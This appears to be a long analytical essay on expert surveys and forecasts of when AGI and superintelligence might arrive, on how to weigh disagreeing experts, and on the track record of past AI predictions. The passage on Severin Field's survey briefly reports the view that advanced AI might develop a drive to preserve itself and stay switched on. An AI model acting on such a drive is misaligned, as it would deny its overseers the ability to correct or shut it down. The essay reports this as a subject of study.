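Each respondent gives only three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. The team fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points to get probabilities for the years in between. It then averages everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year when this average reaches 50%.

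A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass through two points but usually not through three. Adamczewski found a case where a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Such errors hardly affect the overall result, but the method of averaging matters more. If three researchers give chances of 2%, 10% and 90% for the same year, the mean is 34% and the median is 10%. A confident minority therefore pulls the mean up in the early years, while a doubtful minority holds it down in the late ones.

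Averaging the years instead would not give a useful forecast. Respondents' mean answer for when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do all occupations was roughly 784,000 years away, because a few people typed enormous numbers.

Adamczewski pooled the 2023 answers differently, combining tasks with occupations and using medians. He got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The same answers can therefore give a 50% chance by 2047 or by 2073, depending on the analysis, and Adamczewski has very little confidence that medians are better than means here. His most useful finding is that, for 2048, a quarter of the respondents gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%.

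### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people repeatedly, so that the institute can later check who was right. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel started in 2025 with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also questions 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics.

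*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey about AGI from April and May 2026. Its main definition of AGI is a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. (A footnote gives a much stricter definition, which requires beating the top human performance.) The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

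It would be easy to report this as "experts expect AGI by 2050", but the dates apply only if AGI arrives this century. To get rough overall chances, one has to multiply by the 80%:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50% around 2057.

These figures are rough because each median may come from a different person. Suppose three experts give chances of 95%, 80% and 40% that AGI comes before 2100, and chances of 60%, 10% and 25% that it comes by 2039 if it comes before 2100. The medians are 80% and 25%, which again multiply to 20%. But the experts' own overall chances of AGI by 2039 are 57%, 8% and 10%, with a median of 10%. The institute could work out the true figure from the individual answers. The question is also about whether the panel will agree that AGI has arrived, which could take a few years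 longer than AGI itself.

The panellists also compared AI's likely impact by 2040 with that of earlier technologies. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that it would resemble a technology of the century, such as electricity, a 24% chance for a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and an 11% chance for something on the scale of the rise of humans. The last two add up to a 35% chance of an impact at least as large as agriculture's, yet the experts gave only about a 20% chance to AGI by 2039. Both forecasts could be reasonable, since AI might transform the world without meeting the institute's definition of AGI. The combined 35% is also based on means, which a confident minority can raise, while the 20% comes from medians.

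The experts are far more cautious than the people who run the companies. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted AI systems broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. They also disagree with one another. In 2025 the most confident quarter gave at least an 81% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. The least confident quarter gave 30% or less. (The Riemann hypothesis is on the list, so they had their answer fourteen years early.)

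### The 23% that was not a probability

The institute made a mistake with one of its first results. It had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and develops new cures for cancer by itself. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

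A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the experts had predicted what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best matched reality, not how likely that scenario was. Similarly, a pollster who predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose one panellist thinks there is a 20% chance of changes so dramatic that 95% of the panel will vote "rapid", and otherwise expects only 5% to do so. The predicted share is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 5%, or 23%. A second panellist is sure that the outcome in 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23% will vote "rapid". Both give the same forecast, although the second thinks the rapid scenario has almost no chance of winning the vote.

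The institute corrected its wording but said the report's main findings still stood. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, adds that many panellists probably misread the question, which was long and complicated. If they gave ordinary probabilities instead, the first report may have been roughly right by accident. Nobody can tell from the answers whether they did, so the 23% is best left out of any argument about timelines.

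### Choosing the respondents

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked its participants, leading figures in AI safety, when AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. The median of the 59 published answers was 2033, and 73% of respondents gave 2035 or earlier. AGI here meant systems able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Several respondents said that the inclusion of manual jobs had made their dates later.

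Including manual work makes this definition harder to meet than LEAP's, but leaving out the hardest tenth of jobs makes it easier. Still, the choice of respondents probably explains most of the gap between 2033 and the 2050s, because someone who expects AGI in 2090 is unlikely to make a career of preventing disasters from it. People in AI safety may also have thought harder about timelines than most researchers have, in which case their dates deserve more weight, but a survey of people who chose the field because they were worried can't show whether they have.

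Selection can also work in the other direction. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, published the answers of 475 people, mostly academics. Of these, 76% thought, as LeCun and Marcus do, that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

But this question was about methods, though people often cite it as evidence about dates. Researchers can think AGI needs a breakthrough and still expect it soon. In a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Yet 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, a total of 66%. Since 66 and 52.4 add up to 118.4, at least 18% must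 have given both kinds of answer. Presumably they expect the breakthrough soon.

Cybernews's respondents were more cautious about superintelligence. Only 5.9% said it already existed, and 69.6% thought it needed a breakthrough, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. But 26.2% thought AI could already improve itself in a loop with little human help. Cybernews surveyed 103 people, so each of these percentages could be off by about ten points through chance alone, even if it had chosen them at random.

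Experts' professions seem to make little difference to their forecasts. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of its computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on many questions. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. Superforecasters used to be more cautious than experts. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasting experts gave a 20% chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, while superforecasters gave 8%. By May 2026, however, the superforecasters' median date for AGI on LEAP was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts' median of 2050.

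### Late answers and missing people

Grace's team published its latest survey results 21 months after collecting the answers. At the pace METR has measured since 2024, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles five to seven times in that period. LEAP publishes much faster, but its AGI forecasts still predate the Riemann proof and METR's November 2026 report on faster AI research at Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some people in AI safety who used to fear rogue superintelligence in perhaps a decade now fear it within a few years, and that some sceptical observers have partly changed their minds. It is unknown whether ordinary conference authors have also changed their views.

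These surveys also include few staff from the leading companies. Grace's team finds its respondents through published papers, and the companies publish less than they used to. In LEAP's first waves, only 20 of the more than 300 experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Such staff are the most likely to have used models that the public hasn't seen. They also have a financial and reputational stake in the answer, so including more of them would add both information and bias.

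Nine in ten of the people Grace's team invited didn't reply. If 60% of those who replied hold some opinion, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anything from 6% to 96%. The real error is surely much smaller. The team explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it pays respondents and that its invitation mentions only "the future of AI progress", so that people who worry about AI have no special reason to accept. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Another survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a response rate of 4%.

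The team also found that in 2023 people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely than average to take part and tended to expect HLMI sooner, so a perfectly representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. Its strongest check concerns estimates of danger. In 2023 people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else, 5%. (The median for all respondents rose to 10% in 2024.) This makes it unlikely that the 5% figure came from worried people replying in large numbers, but it doesn't show that the respondents' timelines are typical.

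One participant in an online discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued sensibly that non-response distorts comparisons between questions less than it distorts individual figures. A similar argument applies to comparisons between years. If much the same kinds of people decline each time, the shift in the forecast from 2061 to 2042 is better evidence about researchers' opinions than the 2042 figure itself, although the response rate fell from 15% to 10% between the last two rounds.

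## Who is an expert here, and is there a consensus?

A survey gives every answer equal weight. A layperson who hears a researcher at an AI company, an academic critic, an economist and a superforecaster contradict one another wants to know whose answer deserves more weight, but can't judge this by checking their work. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this the novice/expert problem. He disagreed with the philosopher John Hardwig, who had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is always blind. Goldman thought that someone who can't judge two experts' reasons may still have evidence about which expert is more likely to have good ones.

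Goldman defines an expert as a person with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to use them to answer new questions. Nobody can yet say who meets that standard on superintelligence, because that depends on who turns out to be right. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. All four people could be experts in the weaker sense even if most of them are wrong.

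### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five things a novice can use to judge experts: the arguments they exchange, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Agreement needs a longer discussion, which comes later.

A novice usually can't tell whether a technical premise is true, but may notice that one side answers every objection while the other ignores them. Goldman treats this as modest evidence that the side that answers has more expertise. In this debate, the test favours neither side consistently. Believers can now answer Thorstad's challenge with METR's data on task lengths, but they have no comparably specific answer to the sceptics' point about bottlenecks. The company researcher has a special difficulty, because much of the best evidence about how far AI speeds up AI research is confidential. Goldman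 also warns that quick, smooth answers may show only that someone is practised at debating, and this warning applies when the debate takes place on X.

Credentials are of limited help in deciding who is an expert here. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio warn that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, but LeCun puts the chance of that at practically zero. Credentials are also specific to particular skills. A job at a leading AI company is good evidence that someone can train models. An economics doctorate is relevant to how fast a new technology changes the economy, but much less so to whether machines will take over AI research. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that AI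 researchers know the subject without being skilled forecasters, that superforecasters are skilled at forecasting but lack knowledge of the subject, and that nobody has an empirical basis for weighting one group against the other.

Interests are easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Part of the gap may not be due to bias, if companies fund trials of their more promising drugs. Researchers at AI companies often hold shares that gain value when investors believe in powerful AI. But many of them took the job because they already believed in it, so their financial interest may be a result of their opinion.

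Academic critics have interests too. Someone who announced in 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall has a reason to want that to be true. An economist usually has less at stake personally, but Goldman worries more about biases shared across a whole discipline, because colleagues who share a bias won't point it out. Economists have studied many technologies that took decades to spread, and may be too quick to assume that the next one will. Superforecasters have the best incentive of the four, since their standing depends on accuracy, but that incentive is weak for a question about 2050, which nobody will score for decades.

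The companies' spending on AI shows that their executives are serious, but not that they are right. Sarma and colleagues put the AI investment of four large technology companies at more than $300 billion a year, and some people treat such spending as evidence of what the companies really believe. But the companies that spend the most tend to make the boldest forecasts, and they need the forecasts to justify the spending. A company may also invest only because it fears that a competitor will get there first.

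Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people can predict an eclipse, but anyone in the right place on the day can see whether the astronomer was right. Of the four, only the superforecaster has a long record of predictions that a novice can check, and it doesn't cover superintelligence.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that a novice's efforts to identify the expert in such cases won't reliably lead to a better justified judgement. That seems about right for the general question of whether superintelligence is near, because Goldman's evidence doesn't pick out one of the four people as the expert. His evidence is more useful for narrower questions. The company researcher is a good person to ask about next year's models, the economist about how quickly businesses will adopt them, and the superforecaster about any well-defined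 event in the next year or two.

### Experience without feedback

Experience alone may not be a good enough reason to trust someone's instincts about AI. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) concluded that expert intuition is trustworthy under two conditions: the environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied firefighters who made excellent decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

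Nurses in one neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could recognise babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. The political experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed for years did not meet the conditions, and their long-range forecasts were no better than those of people who just read the newspapers. Kahneman and Klein think the task itself was impossible, and ask the reader to imagine how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

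Forecasting AI timelines meets the first condition in part, because some trends in AI are remarkably regular. The computing power used to train the leading models, for example, has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. But nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would take. Forecasting AI timelines doesn't meet the second condition at all. A researcher who has watched hundreds of training runs may develop a real feeling for which ones will work, but nobody has comparable experience with the development of AGI. Someone who makes a forecast for 2040 gets no feedback on it until 2040, and perhaps not even then if they never defined their terms.

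Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, and who may feel equally confident about both. A company researcher who has seen successive models improve and a critic who has found faults in every one have both had plenty of feedback about current systems. Each may carry the resulting confidence over to the question of whether superintelligence is near, on which neither has had any feedback. Kahneman and Klein found that confidence depends largely on how consistent a person's information is, even when the information is poor. A layperson should therefore give little weight to how sure the researcher or the critic sounds.

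These conditions apply to intuition. A forecaster who builds an explicit model can show their reasoning, and others can dispute each assumption separately. This advantage over intuition is limited here, because the best-known models depend on quantities such as the computing power of the human brain, estimates of which differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Do sceptics know the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) tested whether many AI researchers doubt the warnings about advanced AI because they have never studied them. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and about a tenth were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded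 the survey.

Their opinions fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a tool, and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that might develop a drive to preserve itself. The clusters agreed more than might be expected, since 77% of all respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

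Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence", the theory that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (The share who knew it fairly well or better was 21%, which the paper's abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it.) People who knew the idea better were less likely to think that others overstated the risks, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

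The evidence for this is thin. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation may also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field gave each participant a short passage to read, in most cases one that warned about AI, and it hardly changed anyone's mind. One passage can't teach a whole field, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, the passages would probably have changed a few more minds.

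On timing, the results don't support the explanation at all. About 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and familiarity with instrumental convergence made no significant difference to that answer. People who knew more about Markov random fields, a statistical technique that Field had included to measure ordinary technical knowledge, were more likely to agree. The sample was small, so this is weak evidence, but it gives believers no reason to assume that researchers with long timelines haven't done the reading.

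### When is agreement evidence?

Goldman's remaining kind of evidence is the agreement of other experts. He argues that counting the experts on each side can mislead, though it looks like the simplest method. His example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, even if the guru is usually right.

A second person's agreement with an expert adds evidence for a claim only if that person would have been less likely to agree had the expert been wrong. Suppose an expert would endorse a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 40% of the time if it were false, which gives the endorsement a likelihood ratio of 2. A colleague who agrees automatically leaves the ratio at 2, and so do a thousand such colleagues. But a colleague who checks the expert's reasoning might agree with the endorsement 90% of the time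 if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. That colleague's agreement would multiply the ratio by 1.5, to 3.

The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, finds this too focused on individuals. Scientists divide up the work and criticise one another's results, which makes their opinions less independent and also more reliable. And people who have never met can all make the same mistake by using the same method. Miller proposes asking what best explains the agreement. Shared knowledge is the best explanation, he argues, when three conditions hold:

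- **Social calibration:** the people who agree use the same standards of evidence and the same basic concepts.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence:** several different kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing contrary evidence.
- **Social diversity:** the people who agree are socially varied, so that a shared bias or interest is a less likely explanation.

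Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Miller's examples show what can happen when they are not met. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist seemed to have refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, and physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to live in. Drug companies did not want one course of antibiotics to replace a lifetime of antacids. These separate influences all pushed towards the same error, until Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria in 1984 and cured himself. In another case, experts only pretended to agree. In a 1956 report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences, geneticists hid serious disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would take over the subject.

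Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science, reaches a similar view by studying how scientists work. She denies that there is a single scientific method. According to Harvard's *Why Trust Science?*, a summary of her 2019 book, she bases trust in science on the social process by which scientists vet one another's claims. In the Harvard Gazette's *Defending Science in a Post-fact Era*, she names five elements: consensus, diversity, method, evidence and values. Consensus is an important sign that scientists have settled a question, but it is trustworthy because of the vetting that came before it. Diversity makes the vetting tougher. In *Why Should We Trust Science?*, Oreskes notes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) deliberately recruits authors of different nationalities, races and genders, and that scholars call a similar practice at the National Academy the "balancing of bias".

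The consensus that humans are warming the climate does very well on these tests. Thermometers, satellites and shrinking glaciers all show the warming. The isotopes in atmospheric carbon dioxide show that much of it comes from fossil fuels. The upper atmosphere has cooled while the lower atmosphere has warmed, as expected from greenhouse gases but not from a brighter sun. Scientists in rival countries accept the conclusion, and so do governments that depend on selling oil, even though the IPCC's summaries need their approval line by line.

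Nothing comparable exists for superintelligence, either for or against. Researchers don't agree about what counts as evidence. Many believers extend trend lines, but one of Field's respondents dismissed the method altogether, "otherwise I would be a very rich man investing in the stock market". Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The evidence is also mixed. AI has improved rapidly on tasks that a program can mark, but Kirgis and colleagues found much poorer results in open-ended research. Respondents to the big surveys are geographically diverse, but nearly all of them chose to make a career of AI.

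The comparison is a little unfair, because the climate consensus explains something that has already happened. An AI timeline is more like a climate forecast, such as how much the world will eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubles. Even for that question, the IPCC could give a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C in 2021. AI researchers can't agree on a similar range, or on what to measure.

### How 1,580 people can count as ten

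Even if most respondents to a survey did agree, their number would exaggerate the strength of the evidence. When people make independent errors, the errors tend to cancel out in the average. Errors that people share don't cancel out, however many people one asks. If *r* is the correlation between any two people's errors, the average of *n* people's estimates is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

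effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Averaging *n* independent estimates divides the variance of the error, a measure of its typical size, by *n*. A correlation of *r* between the errors multiplies that variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, so the effective number of independent estimates is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). For the 1,580 people in the latest survey by Grace and colleagues, an illustrative correlation of 0.1 gives 1,580 / 158.9, or about 10.

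If the errors in people's answers have a correlation of 0.1, asking ten times as many people would raise the effective number of independent answers only from 9.94 to 9.99. If each person's date is typically wrong by thirty years, the error they all share is typically about nine and a half years, and it would remain even if every AI researcher in the world answered.

Nobody can measure the real correlation until the true date is known. If it were 0.01, the effective number would be 94, and if it were 0.5, the effective number would be 2. The correlation is surely above zero, because conference authors read the same papers, use the same models and learn from the same teachers. The jump in their HLMI forecasts after ChatGPT came out suggests that thousands of them were reacting to one piece of evidence.

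The same arithmetic applies to believers. The heads of the AI companies hire one another's staff, seek money from the same investors and watch one another's announcements. If the correlation among five of them were 0.5, their agreement would be worth fewer than two independent opinions. A layperson would learn more from agreement among a company researcher, an academic critic, an economist and a superforecaster, because they would be less likely to share the same mistake, but at present they don't agree.

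### A report that prints the disagreement

The nearest thing AI has to an IPCC assessment is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. More than thirty people wrote it, with Bengio as chair. Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A panel of experts nominated by more than thirty countries and international organisations then reviewed the whole text, along with senior scientists, civil-society groups and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The writers considered the comments but made the final decisions themselves, and governments didn't have to approve a summary line by line, as they do for the IPCC. The report makes no policy recommendations.

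The contributors held differing views. The senior advisers included Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Arvind Narayanan, who expects AI's effects to take decades. The writing group included two of the sceptics about rapid transformation, Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, as well as Tom Davidson, who built a model of how AI could speed up its own development.

Bengio and colleagues didn't take a vote or average the contributors' opinions. For AI progress up to 2030, they present four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), each with a historical parallel:

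- Progress stalls, as the speed of passenger aircraft did after 1960.
- Progress slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did once scientists had found the easy ones.
- Progress continues at its recent pace, as it did for decades with computer chips.
- Progress accelerates, as it did with DNA sequencing, and AI matches or surpasses humans at cognitive tasks.

They call all four plausible and don't say which is most likely. They report that some experts find it implausible that humans could lose control of AI, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention. They trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will behave and where people will use it.

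This is the opposite of what the geneticists did in 1956, and much more honest. But a forecast that runs from stagnation to human-level AI can hardly turn out wrong, and it gives readers little help in deciding how likely each outcome is. The evidence also stops in December 2025, and the first scenario, in which capabilities stay largely as they were, already looks out of date.

### "The consensus is against it"

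Whether this common description is true depends partly on what "it" means. If it means superintelligence within the next two or three years, most experts in the large surveys probably thought that unlikely when last asked, and it would be fair to call that a majority opinion. If it means superintelligence at any time this century, the description is wrong, since the median expert on the LEAP panel gave an 80% chance to AGI before 2100, and respondents to other surveys expected superintelligence to follow human-level machines within a few decades.

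Experts have no consensus on superintelligence, even for the next few years. Climate scientists used shared standards to settle the cause of global warming, but researchers have no such standards for superintelligence, and their forecasts are very far apart. It would be equally misleading for sceptics or believers to claim that the experts agree with them.

Bengio and colleagues write that most experts expect AI to keep improving, and few of the sceptics in this debate would deny that it will. Experts still disagree about how fast and how far it will improve. Most surveyed researchers expect human-level AI later than the heads of the AI companies do, but they disagree by decades about how much later.

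## How accurate have experts and sceptics been about AI?

Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence about experts, and people have been making checkable predictions about AI since the 1950s. The early enthusiasts' predictions were decades too early. In the past few years, most forecasters have expected AI to pass difficult tests much later than it did, although they were mostly right that the economy would change slowly.

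### "Within twenty years"

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took thirty-nine. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, which comes close to predicting high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for 1985. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 dates from the same year. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. (Minsky later said that the magazine had misquoted him, but in 1967 he had already given researchers a single generation to solve most of the problem.)

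The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists all of these predictions and many later ones. The roboticist Hans Moravec was confident that computers would have humanlike abilities by around 2010. Yudkowsky guessed in 2001 that a self-improving AI would take off between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Some of the website's verdicts are harsh. For example, it marks Vinge's forecast as false from 2023, thirty years after his essay, though Vinge had also said he would be surprised only if superhuman intelligence came after 2030.

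These failures are weaker evidence against today's believers than they seem. As long as human-level AI doesn't exist, every forecast of it that has fallen due must have failed, and that will still be true the day before it arrives. Someone who had predicted every ten years since 1950 that it wouldn't arrive in the next ten would not yet have been wrong, but the same prediction would fail in the decade it mattered most, the one in which human-level AI arrived. The failures do show that brilliant people who knew the machines at first hand could be very confident about a date without good reason.

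The famous quotations also come from unusually bold people. When the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed his colleagues in the early 1970s, most of them correctly predicted that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, but their forecast is rarely quoted.

### Ninety-five dates and a spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to use a database instead of anecdotes. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of superintelligence, had searched the literature since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of them about when it would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year for human-level AI, taking the midpoint when someone had given a range. He and Sotala then compared the 62 predictions they classed as expert with the 33 they classed as non-expert.

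Both groups often predicted that AI was 16 to 25 years away. This range accounted for 21 of the 62 "expert" predictions and 13 of the 33 others, and 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. One explanation is that such a date is near enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far away for anyone to refute it during the researcher's career. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age, but rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. They concluded that experts had shown no more skill than anyone else.

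That conclusion rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column that recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, and had counted the 62 entries labelled "expert authority" as expert predictions. That label seems to have meant either an expert's unexplained intuition or a non-expert's reliance on experts. Good, Kurzweil, Moravec and two others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

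Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field. Of the people working specifically on AGI, 54% had given a date 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everyone else. The clustering is strongest among people whose careers depend most on AGI. That could be wishful thinking, or people may choose to work on AGI because they already expect it in twenty years. There are too few predictions to conclude more than this.

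In surveys of AI researchers, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) shrank by more than half between 2016 and 2024, which doesn't fit the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away.

Researchers' forecasts of particular milestones are a fairer test, because some of the predicted dates have passed. In Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey with what AI could do just after ChatGPT came out, and judged that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right". By then AI could write a school essay, for example, but could not fold laundry or master the video game Angry Birds. Forecasts for the next few years were less accurate.

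### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters predicted events related to AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

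| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

AI won Olympiad gold in July 2025. The experts had expected this to happen in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

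If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 2.3% chance will happen about once in 43 times, so the Olympiad result alone proves little. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence against the superforecasters. Dividing the experts' probabilities by the superforecasters' gives likelihood ratios of about 3.7, 2.3, 3.5 and 2.2. If the four results were independent, they would together favour the experts' picture of AI over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But language models improved at all these tasks for much the same reasons. If the four results count as only one, the ratio is about 3, and the truth is probably nearer to that.

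The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year directly from the air, and the experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured 10,000. The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore be partly due to specialists' usual optimism about their own field, as well as to knowledge.

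Over all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. As individuals, neither group beat two simple rules: assume that nothing changes, or assume that the present trend continues. These rules were hard to beat because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

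The participants whose short-range forecasts were most accurate held much the same range of opinions about the risk of catastrophe by 2100 as the least accurate, and every correlation was close to zero. The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust. But how well an expert predicted test scores is almost no help in deciding whether to share that expert's fear of AI.

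### One year ahead

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI progress over the coming year, and 421 people did. The research group Epoch AI reviewed their answers:

| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
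| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Most of the median forecasts for benchmarks were close, and the one for FrontierMath was almost perfect, though partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. Epoch's own reviewer had expected a score well above 50% and admitted giving o3 too much weight.

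Some respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. For the five benchmarks, the ranges contained the result 70% to 87% of the time, which is reasonably good calibration. For revenue, they did so only 58% of the time.

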